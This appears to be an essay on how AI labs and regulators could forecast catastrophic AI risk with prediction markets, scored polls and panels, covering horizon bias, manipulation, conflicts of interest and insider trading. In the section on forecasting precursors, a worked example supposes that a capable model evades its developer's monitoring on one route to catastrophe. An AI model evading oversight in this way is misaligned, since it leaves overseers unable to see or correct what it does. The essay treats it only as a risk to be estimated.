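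Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, calculated this no-trade region and examined 1,787 markets on Intrade, a public exchange that has since closed. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out about 15% of the time, and political contracts at that price about 11%. The bias toward 50 cents was stronger when more than 100 days remained. Page and Clemen concluded that a market on an event a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one. They also found trades near 0 and 100 cents on events more than a year away, which traders interested only in profit should not make. Some of those traders may have enjoyed gambling, and others may have wanted to influence the price, so a 2-cent price on an AI catastrophe contract would be a poor guide to the probability of the catastrophe.

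The obvious remedy is to pay interest on traders' positions, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, the economist Caleb Maresca tested this in 400 simulated markets with AI models as traders. The models received clues about an event that was four days or two years away and had a true probability of 5% or 95%. Without interest, the longer wait raised the average pricing error from about 2 to 2.8 percentage points, far less than the 6 points that theory predicted. Interest removed about 83% of the increase. It had a larger effect on participation, raising the share of their wealth that traders put into two-year contracts from 17% to 62%.

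Maresca's result is encouraging, but he left out very cautious traders because they rarely took part in trial runs, and two years is much shorter than ten. Page and Clemen note that Intrade already paid interest on balances over $20,000 and still had biased long-term prices. Good traders may expect to earn much more than a bank's rate. If the contract's payout grew by 4% a year but our trader could expect to earn 10% elsewhere, she would still stay out at prices between 6.6 and 49.5 cents.

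Delay harms polls less than markets. A $100 accuracy bonus paid in ten years is worth only about $68 today, so a forecaster has less reason to work hard for it, but she has no new reason to misreport. A panel ties up no money. People know less about distant events whatever the method, however. According to the forum post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a market that resolves in a year provides, in its first few days, essentially no information beyond the base rate.

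### Payouts after a disaster

Someone who wins a bet on a catastrophe may be dead, or may find that money buys very little. Let v be the value of a dollar after the event, relative to a dollar if the event doesn't happen. A trader with credence q who buys one contract at price p gains 1 − p dollars with probability q, each worth v, and loses p dollars with probability 1 − q. Leaving aside the wait, she is indifferent when

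qv(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which gives p = qv / (qv + 1 − q).

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe happens. If traders' credence in the catastrophe (q) is 11.6% and they expect money to be worth a tenth as much after it (v = 0.1), the price is about 1.3 cents. A bigger crowd doesn't help, because everyone faces the same loss in the value of money. An observer can't correct the price without knowing v, because 1.3 cents fits a credence of 1.3% if v is 1, 11.6% if v is 0.1, and 57% if v is 0.01. If traders expect nobody to survive, v and the price are both zero.

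The price can also overstate the risk if a disaster makes people poorer but leaves banks and shops open, as it would for the employees who buy disaster contracts to insure their company shares. With v at 2, the same trader would pay up to 20.8 cents. The price of a contract on "AI catastrophe" that covered both a financial crash and a pandemic would contain both errors.

Scoring people on outcomes distorts a poll in the same way. A forecaster who reports x expects a Brier penalty of qv(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which is smallest when x equals the indifference price, 1.3%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee who must estimate the chance that her company will go bankrupt next quarter and is rewarded after the quarter ends. Her best answer is zero, because a bankrupt company won't pay her.

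The bankruptcy problem could affect an AI lab's internal market even for harms far short of a global catastrophe. Suppose staff think the company has only an even chance of being able to pay its traders after a $1 billion disaster. A trader who thinks the disaster has an 11.6% chance of happening will then pay at most 5.8 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, and a company that follows the 8% rule will skip safeguards it should have bought. Depositing the prize money with an outside trustee would fix this. A trustee would not help with disasters that destroy the value of money everywhere, so an unpaid survey or a panel is safer for those.

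One proposed fix is to pay the pessimist first, as a loan she repays with interest only if the disaster doesn't happen (iter.ca, *Loans are bets on doom*). The economist Bryan Caplan made such a deal with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky got $100 immediately and will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if the world is still here (Caplan, Econlib, 2017).

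The terms of such a loan are hard to turn into a probability. A borrower who discounts the future by 4% a year for reasons unrelated to doom gains from Caplan's terms if she puts the chance of doom above about 17%, or 35% if she discounts it by 2% a year. It is even harder to infer a probability from the lender's side. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway. A lender choosing between the loan and a savings account can ignore the chance of doom, because neither would be of any use after the end of the world.

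In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a later deal in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date, less than four years away. At a 4% discount rate, Colbourn gains only if the chance of doom is above 41%. But lenders risk not being repaid. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* points out that a borrower who spends the money will have nothing to repay it with. A borrower with collateral to offer might as well sell it and spend the proceeds without betting.

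In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested a different fix, which was to let people trade tickets to a refuge that would protect them in a disaster. Unlike a dollar, a ticket would be worth most after the event. Its price would depend on the probability of disaster, but also on how well the refuge worked and whether its administrators would honor the ticket. After Hanson's follow-up post on the same blog, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a reader objected that inferring a probability from such prices was not nearly as simple as Hanson had made out.

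A lab could more easily run markets on events that might precede a catastrophe, such as the theft of a model, than on the catastrophe itself. Money would keep its value after such an event, and traders would get paid sooner. Somebody would still have to judge how likely a catastrophe would be after a theft.

### Answers that nobody can check

Some forecasting questions can't be settled even after their deadline. If a lab adds a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether something would have gone wrong without it. For such questions, economists and computer scientists have designed ways to pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's.

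Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which participants take turns to change a probability and can see all the earlier changes. After each turn, there is a small fixed chance that the market ends. The organizers then treat the last participant's probability, r, as if it were the outcome. Someone who moved the probability from "old" to "new" receives

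b × [r ln(new/old) + (1 − r) ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))].

The payment is the payoff from Hanson's market maker, averaged over the two outcomes and weighted by the market's final probability. If the market maker's liquidity parameter is $1,000, a participant who moves the probability from 5% to 10% gains $58 if the market ends at 15% and loses $17 if it ends at 5%. The last few participants get a flat fee, because nobody who trades after them knows much more than they do.

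The last participant has seen everyone's changes, so her probability should reflect the most information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each person's best strategy if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities, reasons perfectly and doesn't mind risk, and that their clues are independent given the true answer. Assessors who have all read the same evaluation report don't meet that last condition. Participants could also agree to leave the probability where it started. This is less attractive in theory because they would earn nothing, but staff who feared annoying their managers might give up a small bonus.

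Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij compared ordinary markets with otherwise identical ones that paid out based on something internal to the market, and found that the two were about equally accurate on average. Ford's features market, which also paid according to its own final price, was badly calibrated, though it had other flaws.

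Reciprocal scoring, which the persuasion tournament used for its long-range questions, pays people for predicting another group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it on questions that did resolve, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to different prize rules. People who aimed to match a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people whose prizes depended on the actual outcomes, and both groups did better than people who had only a random chance of a prize. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, those scored on outcomes did slightly better than those scored against the panel.

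Lehmann points out that these participants were trying to match people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves. Two groups of colleagues predicting each other might behave differently. The method also works badly when one person knows something the others don't. If the assessor who said 40% expects the other group's median to be 5%, she gets the best score by reporting 5%, even if she alone has read the worrying test log.

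Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With five people it is 59%, and even if one of them finds it, the median may not move. People might put in little effort, or collude with a friend on the other team. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, though shared sources could also explain that.

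In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers score higher when they turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of staff say a model is dangerous and the average prediction was 15%. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69 points, and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. People also receive a score for their predictions. The idea is that people who hold an opinion take it as a sign that others share it, so they expect their own answer to be more common than others predict.

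According to Lehmann, most experiments on the truth serum didn't explain it to participants and only told them that honesty would earn them the most. That message helps. In one experiment, 81% of students said they would vote for a donation when the vote was hypothetical, but only 40% did when it was real. The message lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%. But organizers could send the message without using a scoring scheme, and it isn't always true. In tests of a related scheme called peer prediction, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed over 25 such mechanisms and doesn't yet recommend any for use in policy or business.

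Even a truth serum that worked perfectly would only reveal what people believe, including any errors they share.

### What a hundred clean releases prove

Track records can't show whose probabilities to trust on rare harms, even if money keeps its value and every question resolves. If each release carried an independent 1% risk of harm, 100 releases would all be harmless 37% of the time. At a 3% risk, they would all be harmless about 5% of the time. So 100 harmless releases are good evidence against a 3% risk but weak evidence against a 1% risk. Equally strong evidence against a risk of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 harmless releases, or a thousand years for a lab with three major releases a year.

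After 100 releases without harm, the evidence favors the earlier panel that always said 0.1% over the one that always said 1% by only 2.5 to 1. A manager who trusted them equally at the start should now give the 0.1% panel a 71% chance of being right. If exactly one release had caused harm, the evidence would favor the 1% panel by about 4 to 1. Real releases provide less evidence than this because they aren't independent. Successive models share training methods and safeguards, and a clean record for weaker models may be weak evidence about a stronger one.

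This problem affects all three methods. A market would move money to the optimists, a weighted average would give them more influence, and a panel would grow more confident, all on thin evidence. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that organizers with enough resources find their best forecasters the way the Good Judgment Project did. That method needs at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, so it works only for more common events.

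### Forecasting the steps toward a catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* replies that much of these forecasts' value to policymakers comes from identifying precursors to catastrophe. Some of those precursors are near enough in time that forecasts of them can be scored.

Suppose a panel breaks one route to catastrophe into three steps. It gives a 50% chance that a model can run week-long research projects unaided by 2028 (A), a 20% chance that the model evades its developer's monitoring if A happens (B), and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if both A and B happen (C). Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by this route. The panel could score its forecast for A in 2028, and a market on A would lock up money only until then and pay winners while dollars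 still had their normal value.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If B has only a 2% chance without A, its overall chance is 11%. An organizer who asks for the overall chance by mistake will calculate a total of 0.55%, about half the correct answer. Small errors in the same direction also build up. Six steps at 50% each give a total of 1.6%, but if the assessors put each step at 40%, the total falls to 0.4%.

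A chain of steps also leaves out other routes, such as people misusing a weaker model, but listing every route can make the estimate too high. Page and Clemen cite research showing that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and don't adjust enough. If a form lists 20 routes and nobody likes to enter less than 1% for any of them, the total will be around 20%. An organizer should also ask for the overall probability and have assessors explain any mismatch. Each assessor should multiply the probabilities of her own steps before anyone averages the results. For the pessimist and the optimist who forecast a safeguard test and an attack, averaging the steps first gave 25%, while averaging their products gave 41%.

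The research group Rethink Priorities notes that relying on milestones partly replaces the original question with the question of which milestones predict the outcome, and how well. If two assessors agree about a milestone but one gives the outcome a 50% chance and the other 0.1%, their scores on the milestone can't show who is right about the outcome.

Choice-matching, another scheme that Lehmann reviews, tries to keep people honest about distant questions. It pays each person partly for her own near-term forecasts and partly for those of people who gave the same answer to the distant question. Someone who expects a catastrophe should think that others who expect one will make the best near-term forecasts, so she expects to earn more by answering honestly. This works only if people agree on how the near-term and distant questions are related. In a Warsaw survey that paired solar panels with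 reforestation, only 54% of participants thought support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite.

Near-term steps are most useful to an institution that has written down its conditional probabilities in advance. If A happens, the panel can raise its estimate for this route from 1% to 2% without another meeting. If A hasn't happened by 2028, its estimate for this route by that date drops to zero, though the panel would need a new deadline to cover the rest of the decade. An agency that had decided to act at 1.5% would therefore have good reason to pay for an accurate forecast of A.

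## Incentives, secrecy and decisions based on the forecast

An agency that promises to act on a forecast can make the forecast impossible to get right. Suppose it will buy the $80 million of safeguards whenever a market puts the chance of serious harm above 8%. The chance is 11.6% without the safeguards and zero with them. If the price is above 8 cents, the agency buys the safeguards and the contract becomes worthless. Otherwise, the agency does nothing and the contract is worth 11.6 cents. No price traders could settle on would match the contract's value. A scored poll has the same problem, since anyone who expects the agency to act should report a probability near zero.

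The agency can avoid this problem by asking for a conditional forecast, here the chance of harm given that it doesn't buy the safeguards. But people tend to read a conditional forecast as an estimate of what the decision would cause, and the two can be very different.

### Why a low forecast given release can mislead

Suppose half of a lab's models are safe, with a 1% chance of an incident after release, and the other half are unsafe, with a 20% chance. The lab's tests always tell them apart, and it releases only the safe ones. A forecaster asked for the chance of an incident given a release should say 1%. A manager might take this to mean that releasing models is nearly harmless and drop the tests to save time. The lab would then release everything, and the average risk per release would be 10.5%.

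The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the lab releases every model but adds safeguards to the unsafe ones, which halves their risk. Incidents then follow 10% of releases with safeguards and 1% of releases without them, so a careless reader would conclude that safeguards cause incidents.

Medical researchers know this problem well. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to be diabetic. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death a little at most.

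The organizers of a panel or poll can ask the causal question directly, for example "How likely is an incident if the lab releases this model tomorrow, whatever the remaining tests show?" They can't score the answer if the lab doesn't release the model, but they don't need to score it to get a forecast, whereas a market has to base its payouts on something that happens.

### Hanson's decision markets

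Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that institutions should use conditional markets to guide decisions, and he calls government run this way futarchy. A lab following this approach would open two markets on whether a new model will cause an incident within a year. Bets in one would stand only if the lab releases the model this month, and bets in the other only if it runs more tests first. Traders would get their money back if the condition isn't met, so they only need to judge what would follow each choice, not how likely the lab is to make it.

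Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) illustrates the appeal of decision markets with a primary in Maine. After a scandal, the market's chance that one Democratic candidate would drop out jumped from 9% to 96%, and the party's chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point gain by 0.87, the increase in the probability of dropping out, suggests that the candidate had been reducing the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only through the candidate's departure. The calculation was also possible only because the odds moved so far in a day, whereas conditional markets would have shown the estimate all along.

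Dynomight objects that even a perfect conditional market gives the wrong probability for making decisions. If Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, the share price might be lower afterwards because a falling price had led to the firing. Similarly, a lab that delays a model has probably found something wrong with it, and traders in the "more tests" market will take that into account.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has a market whose contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. The organizers flip the coin with the higher price and refund traders in the other market. If the truth about B will come out before the markets close, a contract on B pays $1 if B always lands heads and is refunded if it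 always lands tails, because the organizers will then flip A. Traders therefore have reason to buy B at almost any price below a dollar, even though A is more likely to land heads.

Bolton Bailey set this up on Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Similarly, an AI lab's poorly understood model could look safer than a well-understood one, because traders would expect refunds if the poorly understood model did badly in its final tests.

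In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are badly biased but blames a particular sequence, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. In Bailey's test, prices were right by the time the market closed, but Dynomight had already described a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. A contract on B goes ahead unless the truth comes out first and the coin is a dud, so it goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.41, or 0.795. The fair price is 0.59/0.795, about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the organizers flip the worse coin. Hanson would solve this by holding a new decision market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

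One commenter on Dynomight's post made a narrower defense, arguing that traders overpay only while they expect a refund, so they should stop once their bids might trigger the action. The market could then identify the best option even if its prices for unlikely options were wrong. That would help a lab choose between two release plans, but not apply an 8% rule, because the rule requires an accurate probability.

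Critics of the coin test called it contrived. The Manifold article likens the test to condemning elections because politicians can gerrymander districts. It describes a second experiment, in which users picked their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match through decision markets and beat a single opponent 4–3, but it doesn't treat the win as meaningful evidence. Real labs resemble the coin test in one respect, because test results keep arriving until the day of release. A lab could meet Hanson's condition by finishing its tests, letting the managers who will decide trade too, and measuring the price over a short, announced period.

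*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that bias would remain even if the market made every decision. In its example, a market considers whether to build a wasteful bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that only a thriving economy would approve the bull, they will bid up contracts that pay out if it goes ahead, and the market will approve it. A market could likewise reject a useful emergency audit of AI labs because traders see audits as a sign of trouble. The article's evidence from real markets is thin. It cites Ford's market on car features, where traders may have assumed that any feature the company chose to test must be good, but they could have been too optimistic for other reasons.

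### Paying for honest conditional forecasts

Randomness can break the link between a decision and whatever prompted it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a decision market should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have approved. For a lab, this would mean sometimes holding back a model that had passed its tests. The lab could tolerate the delay, and it would get a good estimate of what happens when it doesn't release such a model, but it would learn nothing about releasing models that fail.

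To learn about models that fail its tests, the lab would have to release some of them. Suppose it ignores the tests 5% of the time and tosses a coin to decide whether to release. The forecast chance of an incident given release rises only from 1% to about 1.5%, because nearly all released models have still passed. If bets count only when the coin decides, the forecast rises to the correct 10.5%, but the lab still has to release the occasional model with a 20% chance of an incident. No regulator should accept that, except perhaps in a small, closed trial.

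Counting bets only in the random cases also makes prices cheap to manipulate. In an example from the futarchy critique, bets count 1% of the time, and officials otherwise follow the prices 80% of the time. A bad contractor that keeps its own price high wins the contract about 79% of the time but risks its stake only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk roughly 160 times the contract's value. An honest trader who bet against it would nearly always get a refund and earn nothing.

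Traders can also profit by steering a decision toward the worse option. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's proof that even a neutral, fully informed trader can have this incentive in certain decision markets. Suppose a lab will pick whichever of two release plans has the lower forecast risk. The market puts plan A at 20%, which is correct, and plan B at 60%, but an engineer knows that B's true risk is 25%. If she moves B to 25%, the lab picks A, and her trades on B are refunded with no profit. If she moves B to 19%, the lab picks B, the riskier plan, and she expects to earn about $242 under Hanson's market maker with b set to $1,000.

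Decision scoring rules remove that incentive. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the institution must give every option some chance of selection and divide each payment by that chance. Suppose the lab picks the plan with the lower forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. It then multiplies payments on the unlikely plan by 1/0.05, or 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the engineer's expected payment is the same as if the lab were certain to pick that plan, so she does best by reporting her honest forecast for both.

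This would make the lab choose the worse plan one time in twenty and would increase the engineer's risk. If she corrected the forecast for plan B from 60% to 25%, and the lab picked that plan anyway and had an incident, she would owe about $17,500. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids both problems by having people forecast something that can be observed whichever option the institution picks. The lab could ask forecasters how many flaws outside testers will find under each plan, and then always choose the plan that looks better. It would still have to judge how well the number of flaws predicts an incident.

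### Manipulation

If $80 million of spending depends on one number, somebody may try to manipulate it. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this kind of manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Traders bought and sold an asset worth one of three amounts. Each knew one amount that it wasn't worth, so together they had enough information to work out its value. Some also earned a bonus for higher prices. The other traders knew these manipulators wanted to push prices up and allowed for it, and the prices stayed informative.

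*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which manipulators can make prices more accurate. When other traders aren't sure what price the manipulator wants, the manipulator's bad trades increase the profit from being well informed, which gives more people a reason to find out the truth.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) ran a harder test in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Eight traders with private clues bet on which of two events had happened, while forecasters watched the trading and invested based on what they inferred. Manipulators, who had plenty of cash and knew the right answer, earned money only when the forecasters invested wrongly. They destroyed the information in the prices and misled the forecasters, although unaccepted offers were still informative. The experiment deliberately favored the manipulators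 and had only one session per condition. But a lab whose share sale depends on a release might behave much like them, since its trading losses would be trivial next to its potential gain.

The best evidence from a working exchange comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* In each of 817 Manifold markets, many about politics, war and AI, they randomly chose to bet enough to raise the price 5 points, bet enough to lower it 5 points, or not bet. Each bet cost at most 200 units of the site's currency, then worth $2 in donations to charity.

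The price gap between the markets the researchers had pushed up and those they had pushed down started at about 10 points. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders seem to have taken the new price as information. In a follow-up on 110 real-money markets, the effects were also visible for the six days the researchers could track, and each trade cost $15.72 on average.

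Markets with more traders than average closed 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus closed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. A lab with an internal market could therefore publish a poll on the same question beside the price, so that traders have something else to check their beliefs against. Rasooly and Rozzi left out most long-term markets, which they thought might be easier to manipulate. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* suggests that paying interest on traders' positions could help protect such markets by attracting more money.

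Moving the price in a thin internal market is also cheap. Suppose Hanson's market maker, with its liquidity parameter b set at $1,000, correctly prices the risk at 11.6 cents. A manager who pushes the price down to 7 cents, below the level at which the company buys the safeguards, gains $51 if no harm occurs and loses $505 if it does. Her expected loss is about $14, and anyone who pushes the price back can expect to earn only that amount.

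In a poll, a false answer costs even less, but each person's influence is limited. If the four less worried assessors all said zero, the mean of the five forecasts would fall only from 11.6% to 8%, because the fifth still says 40%. The person who chooses the respondents has more influence, since leaving out the most worried assessor lowers the mean to 4.5% without anyone lying.

On a panel, one persuasive or senior member can change everybody's estimate. The organizer can also choose which documents the members read, or question only the people whose answers look too high, as METR noted of Anthropic's survey. But a panel leaves written reasons that an outsider can check, whereas nobody can tell from a market price whether a trader was lying or mistaken.

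In the experiments in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on prices and chose worse policies, even in markets without manipulators.

### Staff with a stake in the release

Employees can bias a forecast without meaning to. Many own shares that may gain value from a release, and those who delay a launch may worry about promotion. These pressures apply whether employees trade in a market, fill in a survey or sit on a panel.

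Scoring rules are far too weak to offset such interests. Suppose the company will buy the safeguards, which would delay the release, only if one assessor's forecast of harm reaches 8%. She believes the chance is 10%. Reporting 7.9% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.021², or about 0.0004. If her bonus is $1,000 times one minus her score, the lie costs her 44 cents. If an on-time release would add $50,000 to the value of her shares, the $1,000 would have to be raised to about $113 million to keep her honest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies scoring rules for experts who care about the decision, but an institution would have to know each person's stake to set the payments.

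Many employees will honestly believe that their model is safe, and betting doesn't correct an error shared by the traders who commit most of the money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) models the error in a price as the average of the traders' errors, weighted by the money each commits. If employees commit 90% of the money and underestimate a risk by 4 points, while outsiders commit the rest and are right, the price will be 3.6 points too low. If outsiders committed half the money, the error would be 2 points. The same arithmetic applies to a survey if each group is weighted by its share of respondents.

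Outside participants are therefore the most direct protection against shared interests, but they know less about the model, and some will hope for more work from the lab. A regulator could choose and pay them, but it would have to get them access to the test results, or they would be honest but poorly informed.

Anonymity protects people who fear their managers, but it doesn't remove the incentive created by owning shares in the lab. It is also hard to achieve in a team of 16, where colleagues can guess who forecast 40%. In a market, full anonymity would hide manipulators as well as dissenters. An independent organization could run the survey or the market, keep the names, and give the lab the individual forecasts without names. It could then ask the people with the highest and lowest forecasts for their reasons without identifying them to the lab.

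With small stakes, an employee who can win at most $50 from a security breach has little reason to hope for one or to leave a flaw unreported. But small stakes also make it cheaper to manipulate the price, and they don't reduce the value of her company stock. For a question that could delay a release, an anonymous survey of staff and outsiders, run by someone else, is probably safer than a staff-only market.

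### Trading on a company's secrets

Companies run internal prediction markets to draw on employees' confidential information, but they may fire an employee who uses the same information on a public exchange. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* summarizes a February 2026 Wired report. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed someone who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

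The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts betting on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 brand-new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after Sam Altman was removed as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again. Unusual Whales picked out accounts by age, trading history and bet size, so some may belong to lucky outsiders.

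Prosecutors have since brought criminal cases. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that a US special forces soldier pleaded not guilty to charges of betting on the raid against Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. In May, prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million from bets on what people were searching for. He didn't enter a plea at his first court appearance. Kalshi said it had opened more insider-trading investigations in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it opened over 200.

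Employers have responded with rules. Goldman Sachs banned its staff from trading on certain prediction markets, as Cohen (2026) reported in *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms*. In November, Apple made clear in a filing that employees and contractors may not bet with inside information, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). By then at least half of the largest US banks limited their staff's personal trades, as Haque (2026) found in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*

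These rules are reasonable, but they make public markets less informative about AI labs. Hanson's remedy for biased conditional prices depends on allowing trades by people who know what the decision-makers know, and employers now threaten to fire those people for trading on public exchanges. A public price on the safety of an unreleased model will mostly reflect what outsiders think, plus any information added by a few insiders who break the rules.

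Internal markets allow such trading but spread secrets within the company. If the price of "release by March" falls from 80 to 20 cents overnight, every employee with access learns that something has gone wrong, and any of them could bet on it in a public market. Surveys leak less because only the organizers need to see the results, but the questions can still reveal information. For example, staff who are asked whether a model could help to build a biological weapon learn that somebody is worried about it. A lab could limit sensitive markets to people already cleared for the information, but those markets would have fewer traders.

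### Should anyone publish the number?

The argument for publishing forecasts is that outsiders can act on a warning that the institution would prefer to ignore. Asterisk gives several examples of useful public forecasts. Its writer learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and canceled a trip. In June 2025, many experts dismissed the idea that the United States would strike Iran's nuclear program, while the probability on prediction markets was 58%. If a lab had to publish its staff's forecasts, a regulator could see when they differed from the official rating.

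Publishing forecasts also gives information to competitors and criminals. Thieves would learn from a high market price on the theft of a model's weights that insiders consider the lab's security weak. Employees have another reason to answer less honestly if they know journalists will read the results. A lab could also choose the question and the forecasters itself, then quote a low price as proof of safety. The 2026 proposal *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* supports public forecasting but warns that leading questions and sympathetic forecasters can turn it into propaganda.

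A lab could give the full results to its regulator immediately and publish them some months after the release. Outsiders could then score the forecasts, which would by that time be less useful to thieves. The public would get no early warning, so this arrangement works only if the regulator is willing to act.

Public markets on public events avoid most of the secrecy problem, though insiders may still bet on them. The 2026 proposal, from a member of the forecasting group Sentinel, imagines putting 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each, so that large trades wouldn't move the price much. The proposal says smaller forecasting organizations would probably use $100 million more efficiently, but markets are easier to scale up.

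Its most interesting idea is to tie funding to the forecasts. A funder might promise $100 million for defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and release it in stages, as a trusted forecast of the probability of an attack causing over $1 billion in damage reaches 5%, 50% and 75%. If the forecasts were good, the money would arrive before the attack. Funders who think such an attack is very unlikely could still make the promise, because they would expect never to pay.

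A trigger like this also rewards anyone who can move the price. Suppose a market maker of Hanson's kind could lose at most the $1 million on a question that opened at 50%. If the true chance of an attack is 3% and the price is 3 cents, pushing the price to 5 cents would cost a manipulator about $7,000 in expectation, and an organization hoping for part of the $100 million might think that worth paying. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but Rasooly and Rozzi could still see the effects of their small price manipulations two months later. The funder would be safer releasing money only if the price stayed above 5 cents for some time and a separate poll of people with no claim on the money also gave a chance above 5%.
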